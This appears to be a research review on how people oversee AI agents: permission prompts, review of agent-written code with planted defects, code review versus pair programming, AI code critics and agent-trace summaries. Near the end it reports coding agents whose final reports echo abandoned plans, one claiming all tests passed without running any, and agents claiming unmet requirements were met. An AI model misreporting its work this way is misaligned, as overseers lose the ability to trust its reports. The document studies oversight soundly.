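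Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. For users who skip the prompts, the realistic alternative to a classifier is often no check at all.

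Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies. Developers could let an agent finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, or have the user record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could rotate reviewers and enforce breaks. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers still catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Limiting what the agent can reach can also reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

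### What happens in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

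These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the software flags. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 6 of which contain serious harm. If the software flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all 6 harmful ones in each mode, the shares are still 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Users also choose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to review risky changes to live systems themselves, and anyone who follows that advice moves some of the most dangerous work into manual sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, but changing the threshold fixes neither problem.

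Usage data show that people were already moving away from approving each step before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

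Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. But there are other possible explanations. Users who have turned off approvals can stop the agent mid-run only by interrupting it, and experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. Like a refusal rate, an interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users let through.

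Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude itself classified. For example, a user who knows that a database is about to move to another server can redirect the agent before it builds on the old one. A classifier that compares a command with what the user has already written can't account for the move if the user hasn't mentioned it.

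## Finished code with hidden defects

A defect in finished code can get past a person who reads the code, runs it and questions the agent about it, whereas someone who approves a blatantly dangerous command has probably not read it closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted such defects in a coding agent's work and recorded what people did before handing the code over.

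### A refund that disappears

The 36 participants, most of them intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks. In each task they asked the agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. Before they could move on, the code had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

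The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants worked on one task of each kind in a first round, saw how their three solutions had done, and then worked on another of each kind.

In the billing task, the function had to add up each gym member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The defective version ignored refunds too. Suppose a member pays $50 and gets $50 back. The total should be zero, but the function returns $50. A test with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this, because the function handles cancellations correctly. To find the defect, a participant had to test a refund or notice the mistake in the code.

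Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (of 5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Drops members from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
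| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

The 39% average depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, because the rates for individual defects ran from 8% to 75%. The hardest defect was a one-character error, a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than".

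Beginner programmers resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not predict success.

When the checks failed, participants readily saw that the code was faulty. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) also found that people can often fix nearly correct code once they know it has a bug. They planted small bugs in AI-written code for 917 introductory programming students and used hidden tests to show them each failure. The students tended to edit the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than after failures caused by their own unclear prompts.

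### Where the checking broke down

Almost everyone checked something. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did more than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each attempt to the point where it stopped, which accounts for all 43 failures:

| Where the attempt stopped | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
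| Examined a real risk, but not the one the defect involved | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant who succeeded noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed-case input, and saw the code fail.

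Common review habits don't guarantee a check that could expose the fault. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 63% of developers said they compare an agent's code with the requirements, 56% read the changes and 38% rely on automated tests. Someone could do all three with the billing function without ever trying a refund.

Reviewers can catch far more faults when they know what kind to look for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review code with two security flaws. The code exposed sensitive data in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm. Among reviewers with no special instructions, 3% found the exposed data and 21% found the weak algorithm. Among those asked to focus on security, 46% found the exposed data and 61% found the weak algorithm. Adding a checklist made no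 clear difference, even when it listed only items relevant to that code. The instruction worked without revealing where the flaws were, but whoever gives it has to know to worry about security.

The five misread results have a parallel in older research on automation. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students accepted it. Five of the 11 had opened every reading needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong, but four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw.

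Participants recognised 32 of the 71 defects (45%) and fixed 28 (39%). The four participants who recognised a defect but didn't fix it matter for the comparison with a veto, because a reviewer only has to recognise a defect to refuse the code.

### Confidence among people who missed the defect

After each task, participants rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Mean confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, a difference too small to help a manager decide whose work needs a second look.

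*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found the same thing in a larger group. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. The 86 programmers correctly accepted 74% of the sound assertions but correctly rejected only 49% of the faulty ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. In signal detection terms, a detection rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26% give a d′ of about 0.6. The programmers could tell sound from faulty assertions somewhat better than chance, but their confidence did not indicate when they were wrong.

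Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants spoiled correct code, so nobody can calculate a d′ for their study.

Participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, averaging 4.14 when they resolved the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves nearly a full point more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were informative only when compared with a person's usual rating, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Finding a defect may also make people feel that they were thorough.

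### After people learn that the agent can fail

The share of silent defects resolved rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen their results. They did not check more often, but their checks were more effective. In the first round, they produced evidence of the defect in 15 tasks and recognised the defect in 11 of them. In the second, they produced evidence in 20 tasks and recognised the defect in 19.

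It's unclear how much of this came from seeing the results, because every group saw them before the second round. Practice may also have helped. Participants had good reason to become suspicious, since half of the agent's first versions that passed the checks were defective. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions." But some participants put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

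A visible failure may also sharpen people's attention briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came between. The second group had only six people, and one more success would have doubled its rate. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects that followed a visible failure as on those that preceded one in the same round (40% against 39%). That comparison is also less clear because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure.

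The students in the life-support experiment stayed alert for longer. Half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Reichenbach and colleagues found that only 4.5% of this half accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of the others. Students with the early failure also kept checking more of the relevant readings (97.4% against 92.0%), even through 20 correct diagnoses in a row. But the difference in errors came almost entirely from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. After 20, two of 22 students with an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with three of 22 without one.

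Those students had trained for hours to diagnose faults by hand, so they knew which readings to open. The programmers had to work out for themselves what to test, which may be harder to keep up once an agent seems reliable again.

### Does taking longer help?

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The difference can't show how much the extra time helped them find defects, because the researchers reported the length of the whole task, not the time until participants recognised the defect. Those who found a defect also had to fix it and run the code again.

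Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. This fits the idea that those who resolved it stopped to read and think. But participants resolved the billing defect most often, even though they spent the least time on that task.

An experiment that controlled how long people had to decide provides better evidence. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, with an AI prediction shown for each student. The researchers reversed some correct AI predictions and gave participants 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in random order. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions regardless of time, so extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree with the AI in general.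 Participants had practised the task first, and the researchers had picked cases they should have been able to judge.

The review *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes an experiment on manual software testing in which testers under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour.

But more time doesn't always help. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with advice from an AI that was often wrong. Those who had a larger bonus at risk and read that the disease was life-threatening took longer over each case but followed more of the wrong advice. People who took longer were more likely to stick with a correct first judgment, but only when the stakes were low.

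Reviewers' knowledge probably explains part of the difference. In the security experiment, Braz and colleagues found that reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the exposed data, but not clearly more likely to find the weak algorithm. Many who missed the algorithm said they lacked the knowledge, and a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe won't learn it from a few more minutes with the code.

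### What this says about judging finished work

Besides approving or rejecting the code, participants in "Looks Fine to Me" could edit it, test it and question the agent, yet in 39 of the 71 tasks they never recognised the defect. This is fairly strong evidence that people can miss subtle failures in finished work even when they have the means to correct them. The study provides little evidence on whether steering would have caught more, because no group steered the agent from the start.

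Steering would probably have helped with only some of these defects. The attendance function kept one list of members already seen, when it needed a separate list for each class. An agent might mention that design in a plan, and a careful reader could object to it. The single wrong character in the class-times function would be unlikely to appear in a plan.

Doing more of the work by hand does not necessarily make people better at checking the rest. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three versions of the life-support aid. One only diagnosed the fault and left the repair to the student, another also listed the repair steps, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed. Students showed automation bias regardless of how much of the repair they did themselves.

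*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the missing comparison. In the study, 19 developers used an agent on 33 real issues in software they had worked on before. Those who divided an issue into steps and reviewed each one succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole issue, but they used 11 prompts per issue instead of 7. The developers chose their own approach, though, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the issues they took on. Success also meant that the developer was satisfied with the final code, and the people who missed silent defects were usually satisfied too.

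## Code review and pair programming

Software teams have long used code review and pair programming to have a second person check code. In code review, the second person reads a finished change before it joins the shared code. In pair programming, two people write the code together at one computer, so one can object to a line while the other is still typing it. Researchers have compared the two directly in experiments, though humans wrote all the code.

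### A reviewer can ask for changes

Most code reviewers can do more than veto a change. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) describes the process at Microsoft. An author sends out the changed files with a short explanation. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author answers or revises the code, and the reviewers sign off once they are satisfied.

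Code review falls between vetoing finished work and steering it along the way. A reviewer and a pair-programming partner can both get the code changed, but the partner can question a design before anyone builds it, while a reviewer who questions it is asking the author to throw away finished work. However, the reviewer reads the code fresh. The partner has heard the author's reasons and may have suggested much of the code, so she may share the author's blind spots.

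### Pairs against reviewers

Müller (2005), in *Two controlled experiments concerning the comparison of pair programming to peer review*, compared the two methods with 38 computer science students in Karlsruhe. The students wrote two programs, one to find the zeros of a cubic polynomial and one to solve a shuffle puzzle in a limited number of moves. They wrote one of the programs in pairs. For the other, a student wrote the code alone, and a second student checked it on paper against a list of common errors before the first student could run it.

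The students decided when they had finished. Each program then had to pass 95 of 100 acceptance tests, and the students kept correcting it until it did. Müller measured correctness at both points with a much larger set of tests.

| | Pairs | Solo with review |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed when the authors thought they were done | 54.8% | 42.4% |
| The same, polynomial only | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| The same, puzzle only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
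| Tests passed after the forced corrections | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Person-minutes until the authors thought they were done | 440 | 389 |
| Person-minutes in total | 547 | 512 |

The pairs' programs were better when the programmers first declared them finished, and nearly all of that advantage came from the puzzle. But the results varied greatly within each group, and there were only 19 programs from pairs and 23 from reviewed individuals. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points in favour of review to 33 in favour of pairs. Müller calculates that the experiments had about a 70% chance of detecting a large difference and only about half that chance of detecting a medium one, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

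The difference in total working time was also not statistically significant. Müller counts a pair's time twice, once for each person, so the pairs finished in about four and a half hours of elapsed time. Coding, review and corrections took about eight and a half hours in sequence, excluding the wait for a reviewer.

Müller's earlier article, *Are Reviews an Alternative to Pair Programming?*, examines whether a reviewed programmer could reach 80% of a pair's quality for 20% of the cost, and concludes that one could, with some restrictions. In the combined data, reviewed programmers reached 77% of the pairs' correctness before the acceptance tests but used 89% as many person-minutes to get there.

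The set-up probably favoured the pairs. Müller told reviewers to look only for errors, and not to point out design flaws or suggest better solutions. Because the reviews were anonymous, authors couldn't ask what a comment meant, and one student complained about this. The students had also signed up for a course in which they expected to program in pairs. But review seems to have had some influence even before it took place, since one student reported writing a more understandable program because somebody would read it.

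Pairs had a clearer advantage in a study that included professional developers. *An empirical comparison between pair development and software inspection in Thailand* (2006) compares pair development with formal inspection, a heavier kind of review in which a group goes through the code line by line in planned meetings. In the industry experiment, pair development took about 4% more effort than inspection but left about 40% fewer major defects. In the classroom experiment, pairs produced better software with 24% less effort. Phongpaibul and Boehm (2007) repeated the comparison with graduate students in California in *A Replicate Empirical Comparison between Pair Development and Software Development with Inspection*. They had hoped to learn whether Thai culture explained the result, but most of the students came from India, whose culture they considered too similar to Thailand's to settle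 the question.

Some of the larger differences in this literature come from comparing whole development methods. Müller describes an experiment by Tomayko in which teams using Extreme Programming, which includes pair programming, produced 9.6 defects per thousand lines of code, while teams using a more formal process produced 19.7. The teams differed in much more than whether they worked in pairs, so the gap can't be attributed to pairing alone.

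Most research on pair programming compares pairs with people working entirely alone. *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009) combined 18 such studies. On average, pairs produced slightly better work and finished sooner, but used more person-hours. The improvement in quality came mainly on complex tasks, which took pairs considerably more effort. On simple tasks, pairs saved time but produced worse work. Results differed a lot between studies, and Hannay and colleagues saw signs that studies favourable to pairs were more likely to be published. The averages show what a second person adds, but not whether that person should steer the work or review it.

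Steering can also weaken the check that comes afterwards. In another experiment, five teams carried out the same 400-hour project, three programming in pairs and two solo. The pairs wrote code with fewer defects, but they tested the complete system less carefully and delivered it with more defects than the solo teams. They may have assumed that a partner's attention during the writing made careful testing unnecessary. Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees relied on an agent's plan in a similar way.

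The direct comparisons lean towards pair programming overall, but the evidence is thin. They do little to show that steering is better than only approving or rejecting finished work, because the reviewers and inspectors in them could also get the code changed.

### What reviewers comment on

Programmers say they review code mainly to find defects. Of the 873 programmers who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44% ranked that reason first. Bacchelli and Bird then sorted 570 review comments from 200 discussions and found that only 78 (14%) concerned defects. More than twice as many (165) proposed improvements such as clearer code or removing unused lines.

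Most of the defects were small. Of the 78 comments, 65 were about logic errors, such as a wrong condition, while only 6 were about high-level problems and 5 about security. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code.

These figures aren't detection rates, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. Perhaps the programmers had left few to find. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, so it leaves out changes that a reviewer approved without comment. But Bacchelli and Bird also watched 17 people review code and interviewed them, and those conversations suggest a different explanation, that reviewers often don't understand the change well enough to find deep problems.

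Questions and answers about what a change did and why made up the second-largest group of comments. In the survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said people who know the files give different feedback. They described this feedback as more detailed and more likely to point out subtle defects. Reviewers talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases.

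A partner in a pair gets much of this understanding by being present while the code is written. That may be the best argument for steering in this literature, though it rests on what the second person knows. A reviewer who already knows the code well, or who can question the author, gets some of the same benefit without steering.

### Planted security flaws

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) measured how often reviewers notice a particular flaw. They planted it in a change of about 140 lines to a system for managing employees' vacations, then gave the change to 146 people, most of them working software developers, without mentioning security.

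Eighty people got a version that was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for ordinary text. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Both flaws arise because the code trusts whatever the user types, but only SQL injection is a textbook example.

After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

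| Planted flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

The group given the unchecked number doesn't seem to have been less careful. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, and 56% of that group found it, compared with 49% of the others. Reviewers apparently recognised SQL injection because they had seen it before, whereas to find the unchecked number they had to imagine how somebody might misuse the code.

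Reviewers who believed the warning had enough reason to veto the change. To steer it toward the right correction, they also had to know what was wrong, and 60 of the 146 never found out. Eight of those who missed the unchecked number mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. In a real review, they might have had the bug fixed and then approved code that was still unsafe.

A warning may also be less useful if it comes after the first review. In the later experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling reviewers at the start to look for security problems helped a great deal. Both experiments used only code with a security flaw, so neither shows how often such warnings would lead people to reject sound work.

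### When AI writes most of the changes

All of this happened when people wrote code slowly enough for others to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged into the shared code. By April 2026 the average developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

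The amount of code grew much faster than the number of people reviewing it, and each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded mostly by handing review to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

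Human review became closer to simply accepting or rejecting code. Reviewers have to write something to get code changed, but the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half, while the share with silent approval held steady. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show how many.

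Reviewers didn't give AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. The decline in human review occurred across the whole company as the volume grew.

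Public projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

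*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without any explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved contributions from people with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, whereas the reverse was true of purely human work. If Bacchelli and Bird are right that a useful review depends on familiarity with the code, these changes need a knowledgeable reviewer more than most.

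### Why few reverts prove little

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly at the company in He and colleagues' study. In the one or two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code.

This is decent evidence that quality did not collapse. If lenient review had let badly broken code through, people would have noticed and reverted it. But developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a problem and traced it to that change, and subtle failures are hard to notice. The gym billing function that ignored refunds could run for months before a member complained, and by then a developer would probably write a fix instead of reverting the original change.

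Suppose that 2% of a company's changes break something obvious and that developers revert all of them. Another 2% contain a subtle defect, and developers revert one in twenty of those. Reverts then amount to 2.1% of changes. If the rate of subtle defects doubles to 4%, reverts rise only to 2.2%, a difference that ordinary monthly variation could easily hide.

He and colleagues give further reasons for caution. The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall simply because the total grows, and the number of reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times. People may also have given AI the safer changes. The measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and two weeks is a short time to discover a subtle mistake. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

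A better test would be to have experts closely examine random samples of changes merged before and after the shift to automated review, and compare the defects they find. The company could also plant defects in proposed changes, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for agents' output.

### AI as the reviewer

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Some of the training data came from contractors who inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and then described the bugs as if they had just found them.

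The critic caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review similar code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of mistakes in ChatGPT training examples that people had rated as flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. When the researchers adjusted it to be more thorough, it reported more real bugs and more false ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

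The critic was a version of GPT-4, so its scores are mostly of historical interest, but any reviewer, human or AI, faces the same trade-off. Suppose an AI reviewer examines 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a subtle defect. On a cautious setting, it reports 30 of the defects and 50 false alarms. On a thorough setting, it reports 40 defects and 250 false alarms. If a developer needs five minutes to check each report, the ten extra defects take another 17.5 hours to find, or about an hour and three quarters each. That is worth the time for software that controls a medical device, but probably not for an internal dashboard. The estimate also assumes that the developer checks the last of the 290 reports as carefully as the first.

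In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 89% of developers said they verify whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid, and 79% said they use AI to help them understand a change or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% generate review comments with AI and keep a person involved, while 13% to 23% let AI comment on its own. These figures are self-reported, and most of the programmers who missed silent defects had also checked something.

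The study's interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have too many pull requests to read, which fits the order of events at He and colleagues' company. An AI reviewer can read every change and shouldn't lose concentration as the volume doubles. The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code, for instance, did as well late in a session as early on.

Reviewing 84% of pull requests doesn't show, though, how many defects the AI reviewers caught or how many they reported that didn't exist. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such tools. Late in the study, the company also began approving some pull requests after an AI review with no person involved. If similar models write and review the code, they may miss the same problems, much as a partner in pair programming may share the author's blind spots.

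## Seeing an agent's steps before judging its answer

A partner in pair programming can both watch the code being written and change it, so experiments on pairs can't separate the effect of watching from the effect of making changes. Research on Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that uses a web browser, comes closer to doing so. In one study, people could watch and steer the agent, while in two others they saw a record of its steps but could only judge its answer.

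### What Magentic-UI shows its user

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user types a request, such as booking a shuttle to work, and the agent drafts a plan in plain language that the user can edit before accepting. While the agent works, the user can pause it, send new instructions or take over the browser, for instance to pick a different seat. Before an action that may be hard to undo, the agent asks for permission, which the user can only grant or refuse.

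One side of the screen shows the trace, which lists the steps of the plan and, under each step, the actions the agent took. When the agent finishes a step, its actions collapse under a short summary. The other side shows the live browser and a series of screenshots, and the user can click an action to see its screenshot. The final answer appears at the end.

### Steering with the whole trace in view

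*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this trace, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could use all the controls. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Attempts that person and agent got wrong |
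|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The failed pizza order shows how small a missed error can be. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

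In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer, even though they had the controls to correct the agent. Another participant saw that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Nobody ran the same tasks without steering, so the study can't show how many errors steering prevented. A simulation by Mozannar and colleagues suggests steering can help a lot when the overseer knows how to do the task. They replaced the human with an AI model that had a human-written plan for each of 162 test questions. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with the simulated user. Some of that gain came from the simulated user supplying the final answer itself, which it did in 18% of the tasks, rather than from steering.

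### Three summaries of finished work

Many participants found the trace long and repetitive. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had similar trouble with the reasoning agents display, and several skipped it or gave up on it. One said following it too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of shorter summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes wouldn't bring guests.

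The 12 participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could consult the full trace but couldn't change the work.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Mean time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 91.7% | 7.1 min |
| Citation | 52.2% | 83.3% | 4.9 min |
| Specification | 65.2% | 100% | 9.0 min |

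For four of the six wrong answers, the researchers also gave credit for replying that there was too little information to decide. That is reasonable in a study of accept-or-reject oversight, because doubt about an answer is enough reason to reject it.

The specification did best, but each kind of summary came with its own three questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People using the specification opened the full trace most often, eight times versus four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some complained that the list was disconnected from the process, but this may have helped them if it sent them back to the details.

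### How a sensible process hides a wrong step

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that a summary of the process encourages this mistake because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. For example, a reader who sees a flowchart box labelled "compare ticket prices" can tell that the step belongs in the task, but not that the agent compared prices for the wrong day.

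People can still spot a missing step from a summary of the process. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone recommended by at least three people with children. A participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, and rightly rejected the answer. Flowcharts may therefore help people find flaws in a plan more than flaws in its execution.

An agent's own account of its process can also be unreliable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what coding agents planned, did and finally reported in 5,851 real sessions. On average, a final report mentioned about one action in eleven. When an agent kept to its plan, its report matched what it did, but the further it strayed, the more its report resembled the plan. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had not run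 any. The measure of resemblance is coarse, because a typical report contained only four claims. Still, someone who accepts an answer because the reported process sounds sensible may be approving a plan that the agent abandoned.

### A faster check that found no more errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that joined the specification to the full trace. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and users could click a requirement to see the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and a copy of the original trace for the other four. They could search the web but again could only give a verdict.

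The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
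| Time when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed one (of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The small difference in accuracy arose entirely because participants rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the new interface. The new interface may therefore have slightly reduced false alarms.

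Participants who missed an error became more confident, much like the programmers who missed hidden defects in code. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed. A check mark appeared whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, even if the claim was false, and a reader could easily mistake the mark for an independent check.

The researchers also wrote the lists of requirements and assumptions by hand, which no company could do for every task. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models as monitors that pick out decisions a user should verify, such as a change in how the agent scores its results. Grouping the evidence by what the agent had done helped the models in most of the tests. But the tests measured only the monitors' performance, so they don't show whether people who read a monitor's findings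 would catch more errors.

### How much 12 participants can show

A study of 12 people can show that a problem is common in a particular setting. Ten of the 12 aquarium attempts failed, which gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 98% for the failure rate. The task was clearly hard for people like these, who worked in technology and had used agents before.

Comparisons between designs are much weaker. The specification's lead of 26 percentage points over the flowchart has a rough 95% interval from −2 to 54, even before allowing for the different questions. In the third study, the interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time taken when participants found an error includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

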